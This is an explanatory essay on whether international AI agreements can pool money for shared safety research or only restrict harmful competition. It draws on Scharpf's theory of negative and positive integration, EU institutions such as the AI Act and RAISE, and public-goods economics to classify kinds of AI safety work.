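# Can International AI Agreements Fund Shared Safety Research, or Only Restrict Harmful Competition?

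## What is the difference between an agreement that restricts and one that provides?

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are commitments that states or AI companies make to one another about how they will build, test and use AI systems. Some commitments restrict members by having each promise not to do something that would endanger the others. Members can also promise to provide something they can all use, such as research into making AI systems safe, by building it or paying for it.

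- **Release ban.** No member shall allow a company on its territory to release an advanced AI model that no independent laboratory has tested.
- **Laboratory levy.** Each member shall pay a fixed share of the yearly budget of a common laboratory that tests advanced AI models.

A state that signs the release ban sends no money to the other members, but it has to pass a law, give an authority the power to enforce it, and accept that some companies' products will reach the market later. The levy requires less legislation and more money. A parliament has to approve the sum every year, including years when the budget is tight and a party that never liked the agreement is in office, and ministers have to accept that foreign officials will help decide how the laboratory spends it.

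Members would detect breaches of the two agreements in different ways. A missed payment shows in the laboratory's accounts the day after it is due, so members don't need an inspector to find it. A forbidden release is also easy to see if the company sells the model to the public. The testing requirement is harder to check, because a company can run a weak test, or use a model internally for months without releasing it. To catch either, the other members need access to records, staff or computers that the company would rather guard. Verification, meaning how parties check that others keep an agreement, is therefore harder under the ban. Under the levy, though, a member can pay in full and cut its national spending on safety research by the same amount, which breaks no rule and adds nothing to the total.

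A breach is also easier to repair when the agreement provides funding than when it restricts. Other members can cover a missed payment, or the laboratory can shrink for a year, whereas nobody can recall a prohibited model once copies of it have spread.

### Spillovers, shared goods and free riding

States have reason to agree to either clause mainly because AI systems affect people other than those who build and buy them. These effects are called spillovers, or externalities in economics, and they are harms or benefits that one actor's conduct brings to others who have no say in it. If a company releases a model that helps criminals break into hospital computers in another country, the hospital's patients are harmed by a decision they had no part in.

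A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily stop others from using. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as international examples. A freely published method for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models comes close to being a public good, because any laboratory in the world can use it without making it less useful to the others.

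Members share a club good without using it up, but they can exclude outsiders, as the operators of a satellite network can. Large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT, largely fit this description, since a company can serve millions of people with one model and still refuse anyone an account. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) therefore classes them as "quasi-public" goods, and puts the cost of serving one more user near zero. The cost stays that low only while there is spare computing capacity. Blomquist and colleagues count computing capacity, research money and specialist staff among the resources that one user takes away from another.

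Free riding means enjoying a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. A developer free rides if it applies what it reads in its rivals' safety papers but employs no safety researchers of its own. It has an incentive to do this because the company that does the research bears the whole cost, while everyone benefits. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that markets may supply too little AI safety, and they extend the point to states. They allow for an exception, taken from the economist Mancur Olson. An actor with enough resources and enough at stake may pay for a public good whatever the others do, because its own share of the benefit covers the cost. A great power might fund safety research for this reason, though Blomquist and colleagues add that great powers acting separately could also speed up a race among themselves.

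Free riding is a problem for the release ban as well as the levy. If the ban makes a catastrophic accident less likely, people in countries that never signed are safer too, and those countries' companies can sell untested models to customers who are still waiting for the signatories' companies to release theirs. A country that stays out of the ban may therefore gain a market, which is a stronger temptation than saving the levy's fee.

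The levy does not necessarily pay for a public good either. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish safety itself, which protects everybody once it exists, from the tools that produce it, which their owners can withhold. States may well want to withhold these tools, because some safety techniques also make models more capable. A shared laboratory would supply a public good if it published all its methods, but a club good if it reserved them for paying members. Even then, a safer model in a member country would still protect people elsewhere.

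### What safety research and evaluation consist of

AI safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting and limiting the harm they can do. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss its priorities. Eight scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Dawn Song, had drafted the *Singapore Consensus* (2025) for discussion at the meeting. The *Consensus* covers only technical research, not policy research.

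The agenda has three parts. In risk assessment, researchers study how likely and how severe a harm would be. In development, they work out how to specify what a system should do, design it accordingly, and verify that the finished system meets the specification. Control begins once the system is in use. People monitor it and step in when it misbehaves, and researchers also study how power grids, economies and other structures could withstand the changes AI brings.

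Evaluation is mainly a part of risk assessment and involves testing a model for dangerous capabilities, unwanted behaviour or weak safeguards. An evaluator picks a danger, such as the model giving substantial help to someone planning a cyberattack, and writes tasks that would reveal that ability. The evaluator then runs the model on the tasks and compares the result with a threshold set beforehand. If the model crosses the threshold, it needs stronger safeguards or its developer holds it back.

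The procedure is not yet settled. The *Singapore Consensus* lists precise and repeatable measurement as an open research problem, and cites work in which small changes in experimental design produced very different results for the same kind of test. Evaluators also have to keep their tasks secure so that developers cannot tune a model to pass, and outside auditors need a way to examine a model thoroughly without exposing it to theft. These difficulties affect both clauses, because an unreliable test weakens a release ban, and the need for security gives a testing laboratory grounds for secrecy that a publicly funded research centre would not normally have.

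The contributors in Singapore included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Other contributors came from AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, in Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Still others came from universities, including Tsinghua University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley, and from independent research groups such as Redwood Research and Model Evaluation & Threat Research. Contributors spoke for themselves rather than for their employers, and the list of names doesn't show how much each organisation spends. It does show that the people who could staff a common laboratory already work in several countries, some of them for competing companies.

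The same scientists thought it would be in rivals' own interest to share some of this work, including certain risk evaluations and verification methods. They compared the rivals to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information.

### Negative and positive integration

Economists drew a similar contrast between restricting and providing when they studied trade. In *International Economic Integration*, Jan Tinbergen (1954) distinguished negative from positive integration. According to Kol and de Wolff's (1993) summary in *Tinbergen's Work*, negative integration merely reduces barriers to trade, while positive integration creates new institutions that co-ordinate or centralise policy.

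Tinbergen favoured leaving decisions to the lowest workable level, because more people can then take part and decisions cost less to carry out. He thought countries needed to decide together when one country's policy affects another's. The effect can be helpful, as when two governments' measures support each other, or harmful, as when they conflict, and he held that co-ordination improves welfare in both cases. In AI, one state's spending on safety research makes another's more effective, while a state that loosens its release rules to attract developers partly undermines its neighbour's stricter rules.

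*Positive integration and negative integration* (Pinder, 1968) applied these two terms to the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. According to *Types of Economic Integration* (Balassa, 1976), Pinder defined economic integration as both ending discrimination between member countries' businesses and citizens and forming common policies on a large enough scale to meet the members' main economic and welfare aims.

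These terms are not simple to apply to AI. In trade, negative integration forbids *states* from obstructing competition. When a government abolishes a tariff, for example, companies can compete more freely. The release ban instead requires the government to stop companies from competing in a certain way. In *A New Social Contract?*, Scharpf (1996) reserves "negative integration" for the removal of restraints on trade and distortions of competition, and uses "positive integration" for common policies that shape the conditions under which markets operate. The ban would therefore not count as negative integration in his sense.

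Only the form of the duty carries over. Negative integration here means common rules that oblige members to refrain from something, and positive integration means common rules or institutions by which members build, regulate or pay for something together. The release ban is therefore negative integration, whatever its effect on markets. Because the meaning has changed, Scharpf's argument that negative integration advanced more easily than positive in Europe may not apply to governments that agree to restrain their own AI companies, since it concerns governments that gave up trade barriers.

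"Positive integration" covers more than joint spending. Scharpf's examples include common European rules on industrial safety, environmental risks and consumer protection. Manufacturers bear most of the cost of complying with such rules, and governments can adopt them without setting up a common fund. An AI agreement that required every member to apply the same testing rules would also be positive integration, even if it funded no research. Evidence that states can regulate AI together therefore wouldn't prove that they can fund anything together.

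The Hungarian economist Imre Vajda, whom Balassa also discusses, thought Pinder's definition too general for much the same reason. He distinguished opening markets from what he called production and development integration, in which countries jointly plan industries that none of them could develop to an efficient size alone. This kind of integration resembles a common laboratory much more than a shared rulebook does.

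### A ladder of five functions

A finer division than negative and positive is therefore useful. Agreements can perform five functions, and the table gives a hypothetical AI clause for each.

| Function | Hypothetical AI clause |
|---|---|
| Forbid | No member shall allow the release of an advanced model that no independent laboratory has tested. |
| Set common standards | All members shall require the same minimum protection against theft of advanced models. |
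| Share information | Members shall report serious AI accidents to one another within three days. |
| Pool money | Members shall pay into a fund that awards grants for safety research at universities. |
| Produce jointly | Members shall own and staff a laboratory that carries out safety research for all of them. |

Forbidding is negative integration in the formal sense, and the other four functions are positive. Pooling money and producing jointly are separate functions because states can do either without the other. A fund can pay existing universities to do research, with no common staff or building. Members can also run something together by contributing equipment instead of cash. Balassa describes how the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance, the Soviet-led economic bloc, set up a common pool of railway freight cars, along with an international pipeline and electricity grid. The laboratory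 levy described at the start does both, since members pay in and the laboratory does the testing for them.

Evaluation can sit at different points on the ladder. Consider a test of how far a model can help a user break into a computer network. If an agreement bars the sale of models that fail, the test serves a prohibition. If members agree only on the tasks and the pass mark, they have a common standard. If each country's safety institute runs the test by its own methods and sends the results to the others, members are only sharing information. Once developers have learned the old tasks, somebody has to write new ones. A fund to which all members contribute could pay for that, and a common laboratory could both write the tasks and run them on its own computers. A reader who finds "evaluation" in a treaty therefore still has to check who does the testing and who pays.

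States need not agree on restrictions before they provide something together. Economists usually described integration as a series of stages, with the removal of trade barriers first and common policies later, but Balassa reports an objection from the economist Kitamura, who had developing countries in mind. Kitamura held that co-ordinated policy could be important early on, and that countries could in some circumstances integrate a good deal without lifting their existing barriers. By the same reasoning, governments that cannot agree to forbid anything might still run a laboratory together. A ban may even depend on a shared laboratory. The release ban requires an independent laboratory that can test models, and a member without access to one would have to block every advanced model or let the rule lapse.

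## Why are common rules said to restrict more easily than they provide?

The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who based it on the history of the European Community and its successor, the European Union (EU). Several steps of his argument depend on institutions found only in Europe, especially a powerful court.

### Scharpf's argument step by step

In the 1957 Treaties of Rome, the member governments promised one another to remove tariffs, import quotas and other barriers to trade. Scharpf (1995), in *Negative and Positive Integration in the Political Economy of European Welfare States*, starts from this commitment, which no member seriously disputed. The prohibitions were therefore in force before anyone argued about how broadly they applied.

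In the early 1960s the European Court of Justice ruled that Community law applied directly in the member states and overrode national law. An importer could then argue in an ordinary national court that a national rule broke the treaty. The European Commission, the Community's executive, could also bring cases against governments. Neither the importer nor the Commission needed approval from the Council of Ministers, where the governments vote.

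In *What Have We Learned?*, Scharpf (2001) emphasizes the Court's 1979 *Cassis* ruling on a French liqueur that Germany had kept off its market. Until then, a government could exclude goods that failed its own health or safety rules, and the market opened only when all the governments agreed on a common rule. After *Cassis*, each country had to admit goods that met another member's rules, unless it could justify excluding them under the Court's strict criteria. Governments that disliked such a ruling could do little about it, because only a treaty amendment ratified by all 27 members could correct the Court's reading of the treaty (Scharpf 2010, *Community and Autonomy*).

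Common policies, by contrast, needed governments to agree, and from 1966 a single government could block them in the Council. The Single European Act of 1986 brought back qualified-majority voting, which requires well over half of the weighted votes, for most laws on the internal market. Even so, many subjects still required unanimity, and Scharpf found that groups of countries with a common interest were rarely outvoted. Judges could thus extend the prohibitions year after year while common policies were delayed until governments agreed.

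Scharpf feared that states would lose the power to regulate at home before they had agreed on anything to replace it. He drew on the example of child labour in the United States. In the early twentieth century, American states could not keep out goods made by children in a neighbouring state, so a state that banned child labour handicapped only its own factories. Congress was able to solve the problem after constitutional doctrine changed in 1937. In a later book, *Governing in Europe* (1999), Scharpf looks for ways European governments could preserve their welfare states despite similar pressure. Scharpf (2002) adds that common social policy is hard to agree on, partly because member states differ in what they can afford.

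The argument compares a prohibition that governments have already accepted with a policy they have not yet accepted. It does not show that the prohibition was easy to obtain. Every member had to sign and ratify a treaty to establish it.

### The joint-decision trap

Scharpf (1988) had earlier asked, in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, why the common policies that governments do adopt so often turn out badly. He compared the European Community with West Germany, where the federal and regional (*Länder*) governments had jointly planned and paid for university buildings, regional industry and farm modernisation since 1969. In both places, central decisions depended directly on the consent of the member governments, and that consent had to be unanimous or nearly so.

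When governments first negotiate an agreement that requires unanimity, any of them can walk away, so the deal has to leave each one better off. Once the policy is running and leaving is hard, the old policy continues unless they all agree to change it. A single government that still benefits from it can then block a change that all the others want.

Scharpf's main example was the Common Agricultural Policy, under which the Community bought farm produce at guaranteed prices far above world market prices. Farmers produced more than anyone would buy, and by 1984 the policy cost 16.5 billion ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro), or 65 per cent of all Community spending. Critics almost everywhere called it a failure, yet the governments managed only partial reforms.

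This example is hard to reconcile with the idea that international bodies cannot provide. Governments with vetoes had set up an enormous joint fund and then could not shrink it. Scharpf expected joint financing to push spending up, since politicians at each level of government can claim full credit for a programme while paying only part of its cost. In agriculture, the main reason was a bargain in which Germany accepted the farm policy in return for a common market for its industrial exports. German farmers also wanted high prices.

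A common AI laboratory could fall into the same trap. If its founding agreement fixed which tests it ran, and every member could veto a revision, the members might keep paying for tests that developers had long ago learned to pass. They might also distribute the money badly. The *Länder* usually split federal funds by a simple formula such as population, because they could not agree on whose needs were greater. A safety fund run this way would spread grants evenly across its members, regardless of where the best research groups were.

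Scharpf thought governments could avoid the trap if they decided what to do separately from who pays, and if they saw themselves as solving a common problem. A shared sense of vulnerability had helped some small European states do this. Fear of a serious AI accident might have a similar effect, but Scharpf warned that such attitudes are fragile and that governments easily slip back into bargaining.

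### Products and production processes

By the mid-1990s Scharpf had to explain why the Community was adopting many strict common rules on health, industrial safety and consumer protection. He distinguished rules about products from rules about how firms make them. A limit on the lead in a toy concerns the product, while a limit on the sulphur from a steelworks' chimney concerns the process, and the buyer of the steel cannot tell whether the works complied.

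Scharpf ranked the possible outcomes for rich and poor member countries. In the table, 3 marks the outcome each group likes best and 1 marks the one it likes least.

| Outcome | Product rule: rich | Product rule: poor | Process rule: rich | Process rule: poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common high standard | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Common low standard | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| No common standard | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

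With product rules, rich and poor countries disagreed over how strict the common standard should be, but both preferred either side's standard to none. The treaty allowed a country to keep out goods that endangered health or safety, so without a common standard the market would have stayed divided. Game theorists call this kind of disagreement a Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments.

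On process rules, the poor countries did best without an agreement. Their factories were less productive and survived because their costs were lower. An hour of industrial labour in 1993 cost 33 Swedish kronor in Portugal and 204 in Germany, according to a survey by Swedish employers that Scharpf cites. Strict common rules would have put part of Portuguese industry out of business. A lax common rule was unattractive too, because it would have freed German competitors from their own strict regulations. No common standard was better for both rich and poor countries than the existing situation, which was therefore likely to continue.

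As a way out, Scharpf suggested that rich countries could adopt a high binding standard and poor countries a lower one, which would stop countries in each group from undercutting their closest competitors. In his ranking, both groups prefer this to no agreement. A common rule can also be acceptable because its burden falls unevenly. When the Commission switched from limits on factory emissions to limits on pollution in the surrounding air, most of the burden fell on the industrial regions that could best afford it.

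Rules for testing finished AI models resemble product rules. A developer would rather pass one recognised test than a different one in every country, and a government that distrusts foreign tests can keep the model off its market. Both sides therefore lose something if they fail to agree. Rules about training look more like process rules. An agreement might limit the computing power used to train a model, or set how many staff must monitor the training. Compliance would cost money, and customers could not tell from the model's answers whether the developer had complied. A country whose developers lag behind might see such rules much as Portugal saw German factory regulations.

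The comparison is weaker in other respects. A furnace's pollution doesn't affect the quality of its steel, but training determines how a model behaves, and current tests miss some of the model's faults. Evaluators may therefore need the training records to judge the product. Many models also reach customers as online services, and the company runs filters and monitoring during each use. Scharpf found his distinction less helpful for services that customers consume while the provider performs them, because in those cases "the process is the product".

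A model can do harm before anyone sells it, for instance if thieves copy it or its developer uses it carelessly internally. That gives other states a reason to want rules on training, but this reason alone does not make agreement likely. Sulphur from chimneys also drifts across borders, and European governments still found it difficult to agree on common emission rules.

The law also differs. The EU treaty forbade members to use process rules to keep out one another's goods. The EU is freer towards outsiders, and its AI Act of 2024 uses some of that freedom. A company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must document how it trained the model and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, even if it trained the model in California. Because this process rule applies at the point of sale, foreign developers gain less by training elsewhere. It is less clear how far states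 could take this. Scharpf assumes that international trade law, like the EU treaty, generally lets a country exclude harmful products but not products whose manufacture it dislikes.

### Critics who found stricter rules than expected

Several scholars objected that Scharpf had underrated what the Community could do. In his review of the debate, he names Volker Eichener, Mark Pollack, Christian Joerges, Jürgen Neyer and Adrienne Héritier, whose case studies found European rules well above the lowest level that every member would have accepted. This was partly because strict countries had the right to keep their own product rules, which strengthened their bargaining position. It was also partly because the Council often settled only general principles and left the details to committees of experts. Joerges and Neyer found that committee members tended to reason together instead of trading national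 advantages.

Other researchers doubted that competition drives standards down at all. In a study of banking and capital markets, Susanne Lütz found that European countries moved towards the fairly demanding American rules because they wanted access to American investors, who cared about solvent banks and protection from fraud. Hospitals and banks could put similar pressure on AI companies by refusing to buy models that no credible laboratory had tested. But they would have less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers.

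European drug licensing is the closest precedent for a shared evaluator. Jürgen Feick studied the attempts to make European countries accept one another's drug licences. National authorities kept their differing procedures, and mutual acceptance proved so difficult that large manufacturers of new drugs campaigned for a central European licensing body, which now works alongside the national systems. The companies wanted a common institution because it spared them a series of separate approvals, and AI developers could share that motive.

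In *Community and Autonomy*, Scharpf admits, "to my shame", that his original article did not foresee the single-market programme, and he concedes that vetoes do not always lead to deadlock. But his critics' evidence mostly concerns regulation rather than joint spending.

### The EU's money and its AI rules

The EU's common spending is modest for an organisation of its age. Its regular budget for 2021 to 2027 is roughly 1 per cent of its members' combined national income, while the members' own public spending is nearly half. Scharpf had already called the Community's regional and social funds "ridiculously under-financed" in 1988. Common funding can grow in an emergency, however. During the pandemic in 2020, all the member governments agreed to borrow €750 billion together for a recovery programme, which few observers would have predicted a year earlier.

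The EU funds research from its regular budget. Its research programme, Horizon Europe, has a little over €90 billion for seven years, and scientists from different countries apply for the money in joint teams. Countries outside the EU can pay to take part, as Britain has done since 2024, four years after it left the Union. Joint research funding therefore does not require participating countries to accept that EU law overrides their own.

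The sums for AI are far smaller. In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot called RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, to pool computing power, data, researchers and money for AI in science. It began with about €107 million from Horizon Europe, roughly 0.1 per cent of that programme's budget. RAISE is not specifically a safety programme, and it is tiny compared with the "CERN for AI" that some Europeans want, a laboratory modelled on the joint particle-physics centre near Geneva.

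The AI Act has much more force. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales. For a company with sales of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, nearly three times RAISE's initial funding.

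This comparison does not quite test Scharpf's claim, though it appears to support it strongly. The AI Act bans a few practices outright, but most of it is common regulation that the Council and the European Parliament had to adopt as new law, not something a court derived from an old prohibition. The Act and RAISE are therefore both positive integration as defined here, and the gap between them shows that the EU regulates more readily than it spends.

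Voting rules explain part of that gap. The AI Act could pass by qualified majority because it rests mainly on the treaty article for internal-market laws, whose predecessor introduced such voting for them in 1986, while the long-term budget needs every government's consent. The other part is that developers bear most of the cost of complying with the Act, so ministers could vote for it without finding much money in their own budgets.

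The Commission could start the RAISE pilot without a new treaty because governments had already created Horizon Europe and given it a budget. An existing fund can take on new tasks until its money runs out, somewhat as a court can apply an old prohibition to new cases. Such programmes may not increase total spending, however. Scharpf observed that small European programmes were often added to national ones, and thought the interesting question was whether they supplemented national spending or replaced it.

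### Agreements without a court

Most of the institutions that Scharpf's argument depends on don't exist outside the EU. States that negotiate about AI have no common court whose rulings override their laws, and no Commission that can sue them. A ban on certain kinds of AI training would need the consent of each state it bound, just as a fund would, and widening the ban later would need their consent again. Scharpf's asymmetry between old prohibitions and new policies would therefore barely apply.

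A small research fund may even be easier to arrange than a ban on dangerous training. Five willing governments can start a fund, and their research is useful whatever other governments do. A ban is much less effective if the countries with the leading developers stay out, and compliance with it is harder to verify than a payment.

Sceptics can reply that governments agree to the fund easily only because it is small. They will contribute a few million a year to show goodwill, but might not pay for the computing power a laboratory needs to examine the most capable models. Contributions also need renewal, whereas a ban stays in force until a member leaves or breaks it. The right to leave protects members from the joint-decision trap, since nobody has to finance a failing programme for ever, but it makes long-term research harder to plan.

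The European pattern thus has two possible explanations, which imply different outcomes. If courts and voting rules are the cause, restrictions should not generally outpace joint programmes among states that lack a common court. If paying is harder in itself, because the cost appears in national budgets, joint funds should lag behind there too, and should stay small inside the EU even when a majority can decide on them.

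A fair test would compare agreements with similar stakes, because a token research fund is easier to agree on than an inspected limit on training, and a vague promise of restraint is easier than a large laboratory. For a fund, the relevant evidence is its size, whether members cut their national research budgets when they joined, and whether they kept paying after a change of government. For a ban, it is whether members admitted inspectors and held back projects they would otherwise have pursued. If states without a common court repeatedly accepted demanding, inspected limits but let joint laboratories of similar importance run out of money, that would be strong evidence that paying is harder than accepting limits. If the opposite happened, Scharpf was probably describing the effects of Europe's court and treaties, and negotiators on AI need not expect the same result.

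## What kind of public good is AI safety research?

Whether states will pay for shared safety research depends partly on what kind of public good it produces. One rich country can supply some public goods for the whole world, and the others hardly need a treaty to benefit from them. Other public goods require every country to contribute, so a single country that cannot do its part can waste what the rest have spent.

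### The argument for a global public good

In March 2025 Blomquist and colleagues, sixteen authors from universities and research groups in China, Britain, the United States and elsewhere, concluded that, on the whole, governments should treat AI safety as a global public good. They reasoned that, given the spillovers and free riding, the label would justify public spending and point governments to existing arrangements for the climate and public health.

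Four international statements from 2024 used the term "public good" for different things. Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice applied it to technical safety measures and ways of verifying them. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed at the United Nations (UN), applied it to scientific knowledge about AI. A Chinese report launched in Shanghai used it for the ability to govern AI, and a UN advisory body included institutions and infrastructure for poorer countries. A government that agreed with all four would still not know whether to fund a laboratory or train regulators.

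Blomquist and colleagues also give reasons for caution. Only a few companies and states build the most advanced systems, and calling safety everybody's task could weaken their responsibility for it. Companies that have to share their results may invest less in research. Poorer countries may suspect that safety requirements will slow their development, as many feared emission limits would during the climate negotiations. Safety research also overlaps with capability research, which makes it harder to share. Blomquist and colleagues favour building up from national and regional rules, partly to keep responsibility clear. Nuclear safety developed this way. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to reforms in the United States before it contributed to international standards.

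### What users take from one another

A published method is not used up when people apply it, but the researchers and computers needed to apply it are limited. Access to models is also limited. A developer could technically open its model to a hundred outside teams, but each team takes up staff time and adds to the risk of a leak.

A paper describing a safety test may be free to read, but somebody has to run the test on each new model. The method can therefore be worth little to a country that lacks the means to apply it. An agreement that only obliged its members to publish would mostly benefit members with their own laboratories.

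Test questions, unlike methods, wear out, because developers may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, once they are on the internet. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), describes a similar problem with antibiotics. Careless prescribing in any one country can breed resistant bacteria that spread and make the drug less useful everywhere.

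Owners can withhold safety research, though Blomquist and colleagues expect such restrictions to be temporary, because researchers in the field have usually shared their papers and code, and even protected ideas end up influencing others' work. But this openness is a custom, and a company under commercial pressure can drop it. Even a temporary restriction matters, because a method for catching a dangerous fault is less useful if it becomes public two years after rivals have released models with that fault. An agreement can prevent withholding and delay in the research it funds by making prompt publication a condition of the grant.

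### Three ways of combining contributions

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that contributions can also combine in other ways, and that how they combine affects how badly a group undersupplies the good.

Let g be each member's contribution and G the amount they all enjoy. In a summation good, G = sum of g. Cuts in greenhouse gases work this way, since a tonne counts the same whichever country cuts it. In a best-shot good, G = max g, so only the largest contribution counts. Once one country has developed a working vaccine, its neighbours' half-finished ones add nothing. In a weakest-link good, G = min g, so the smallest contribution sets the level for everybody. Disease eradication is an example, because it fails if the disease survives in one country, however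 thoroughly the others have vaccinated.

Suppose three states contribute 6, 3 and 1 units of work. They get 10 units of a summation good, 6 of a best-shot good, or 1 of a weakest-link good. The table shows what happens if one state adds two more units.

| Who adds two units | Contributions | Summation | Best shot | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6, 3, 1 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Largest contributor | 8, 3, 1 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
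| Middle contributor | 6, 5, 1 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Smallest contributor | 6, 3, 3 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

It makes no difference who does the extra work on a summation good, but no amount of extra work by the largest contributor to a weakest-link good would make anyone safer.

Suppose a unit of work costs €1 million and each extra unit of G is worth €0.5 million to each state. Where the two added units raise G by two, they cost €2 million and bring the three states €3 million in total. The state that does the work gets only €1 million, so it won't act alone. If the good is a summation good, the three can share the cost and let any of them do the work, but for a weakest-link good the money has to reach the smallest contributor. If the other two each give that state €0.75 million, it pays the remaining €0.5 million and all three gain.

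Hirshleifer concluded that members undersupply best-shot goods more severely than summation goods, and weakest-link goods less severely. A member that shirks on a weakest-link good reduces its own benefit, and nobody else can make up the shortfall. With a best-shot good, almost everyone can do nothing and hope that somebody else makes the effort. He thought the weakest-link case helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction in experiments where participants made their choices in sequence. Free riding was lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods, as predicted.

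A weakest-link good can still fail because a willing member lacks the means to provide it. According to Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, some poor countries could not eliminate smallpox without help. They received about $100 million in outside assistance, and eradication was worth an estimated $1.35 billion a year to the world.

### Goods that states supply by holding back

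Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) uses the same three rules under slightly different names, and adds a chapter on mutual restraint, subtitled "agreeing what states ought not to do", and another on common standards. The research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduces a table of the resulting five classes. The table's examples of mutual restraint include the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on testing them.

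Each member of an agreement supplies restraint by giving up an advantage rather than by producing something. In his 2006 chapter, Barrett treats such cases as a prisoners' dilemma, in which every country prefers that all hold back rather than none, but most prefers to stay free to act while the others hold back. A state might find it worthwhile to fund a vaccine alone, but it would gain much less by restraining itself alone, so an agreement on restraint has to deter members from breaking it.

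The release ban can therefore supply a public good, just as the laboratory levy can. A state that supports one because it cares about global safety has no principled reason to reject the other.

Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, objects that Barrett applies the term "global public good" too broadly. Barrett includes bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, although people disagree about whether such bans do any good. Anomaly thinks the concept is useful because it identifies outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral views. AI safety research can aim at outcomes of this kind or at disputed ones. Nearly everybody gains if no model will help a terrorist make a deadly virus. But governments disagree about what a model should say on religion or politics, and research into enforcing one government's answer is not a public good for the others.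 A common fund would face fewer disputes if it began with research into preventing harms that every member wants to prevent.

### Five kinds of safety work

Blomquist and colleagues apply the three rules to broad categories of AI safety work. They count common assessment standards as an aggregate effort, basic monitoring in every country as a weakest-link problem, and fundamental technical advances as best-shot problems. The table applies the rules to five more specific outputs and adds restraint, a class taken from Barrett.

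| Output | Main type | Could one rich member supply it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough in alignment | Best shot | Yes, if its own benefit exceeds the cost |
| Body of benchmarks | Summation | Partly |
| Incident reporting | Summation for research, weakest link for warnings | No |
| Security of model weights | Weakest link | No |
| Restraint in deployment | Mutual restraint | No |

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A breakthrough, such as a reliable way to prove that a model is not hiding its aims, would be a best-shot good because every developer could copy it. Olson noted that one country may pay for such a good alone, and Barrett gives the condition. If the benefit to the country that gains most (B1) is greater than the cost (C), somebody will probably supply the good. The polio vaccines met this condition. An American charity funded the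 research with Americans in mind, and people around the world now use the results. If C is greater than B1 but less than the benefit to all countries together, no country will pay alone, and they have to share the cost, as CERN's members do.

The disadvantage of leaving the work to a rich sponsor is that sponsors study their own problems. According to a study that Barrett quotes, only 10 per cent of global research funds in 2000 went to the 90 per cent of the disease burden that affects the world's poorest people. If a single state paid for alignment research, it would likewise tend to study the models and languages that its own citizens use.

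Alignment research is also probably not a pure best-shot good. Nobody knows in advance which team will succeed, so smaller efforts are not necessarily wasted. If three independent teams each have a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Pooled money may do more good supporting several different approaches than building one laboratory with one plan. If progress comes from many small results instead of one large one, alignment research is closer to a summation good. A breakthrough also protects people only where developers adopt it. If it makes models slower or more expensive to run, a developer might skip it, and a single developer that does so could still cause an accident.

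A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. A body of benchmarks is mainly a summation good, because one country's test of biological knowledge and another's test of hacking skill together cover more dangers than either does alone. Pooling helps most clearly here, provided that members write different tests. The risk is that each member does less as the others do more, which Barrett expects wherever additional supply brings diminishing benefits.

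Benchmarks are also partly common standards, which usually become more valuable as more countries adopt them. A mediocre test that every country uses may be more informative than several excellent tests whose results can't be compared. Keeping test questions confidential is a weakest-link problem, because the questions are only as safe as the least careful member that holds them.

A shared register of AI accidents is a summation good when researchers search it for patterns, because 500 reports reveal more than 50 do. For early warning it is a weakest-link good, because if one government hides an accident, the others cannot replace the missing warning, however carefully they report their own accidents. Barrett recalls that the Chinese authorities kept the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, secret, and that it spread around the world within weeks. International rules at the time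 required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

A rich member can pay for the register, and for investigators in countries that have none. But the Chinese authorities knew about SARS and stayed silent, so lack of money was not the reason. When a government or company hides an accident to avoid blame, the agreement needs to protect members that report or penalize those that don't.

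A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If three developers hold models of similar ability, a thief will try the one with the worst security. The best-protected developer could double its security budget and make no difference to the thief. This makes securing weights a weakest-link good, like securing nuclear materials in the table that AI Impacts reproduces.

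Only organisations that hold such models are links in this chain, so help has to reach a few companies and not every member state. A company with weak security isn't necessarily poor. It may have decided that better protection costs too much, because most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. Governments may also refuse to pay for a foreign competitor's security. In such cases, a binding minimum standard could achieve more than a fund. The weakest-link rule fits less well when one model is far more capable than the rest, because its theft would do the most harm and so its developer's security matters most.

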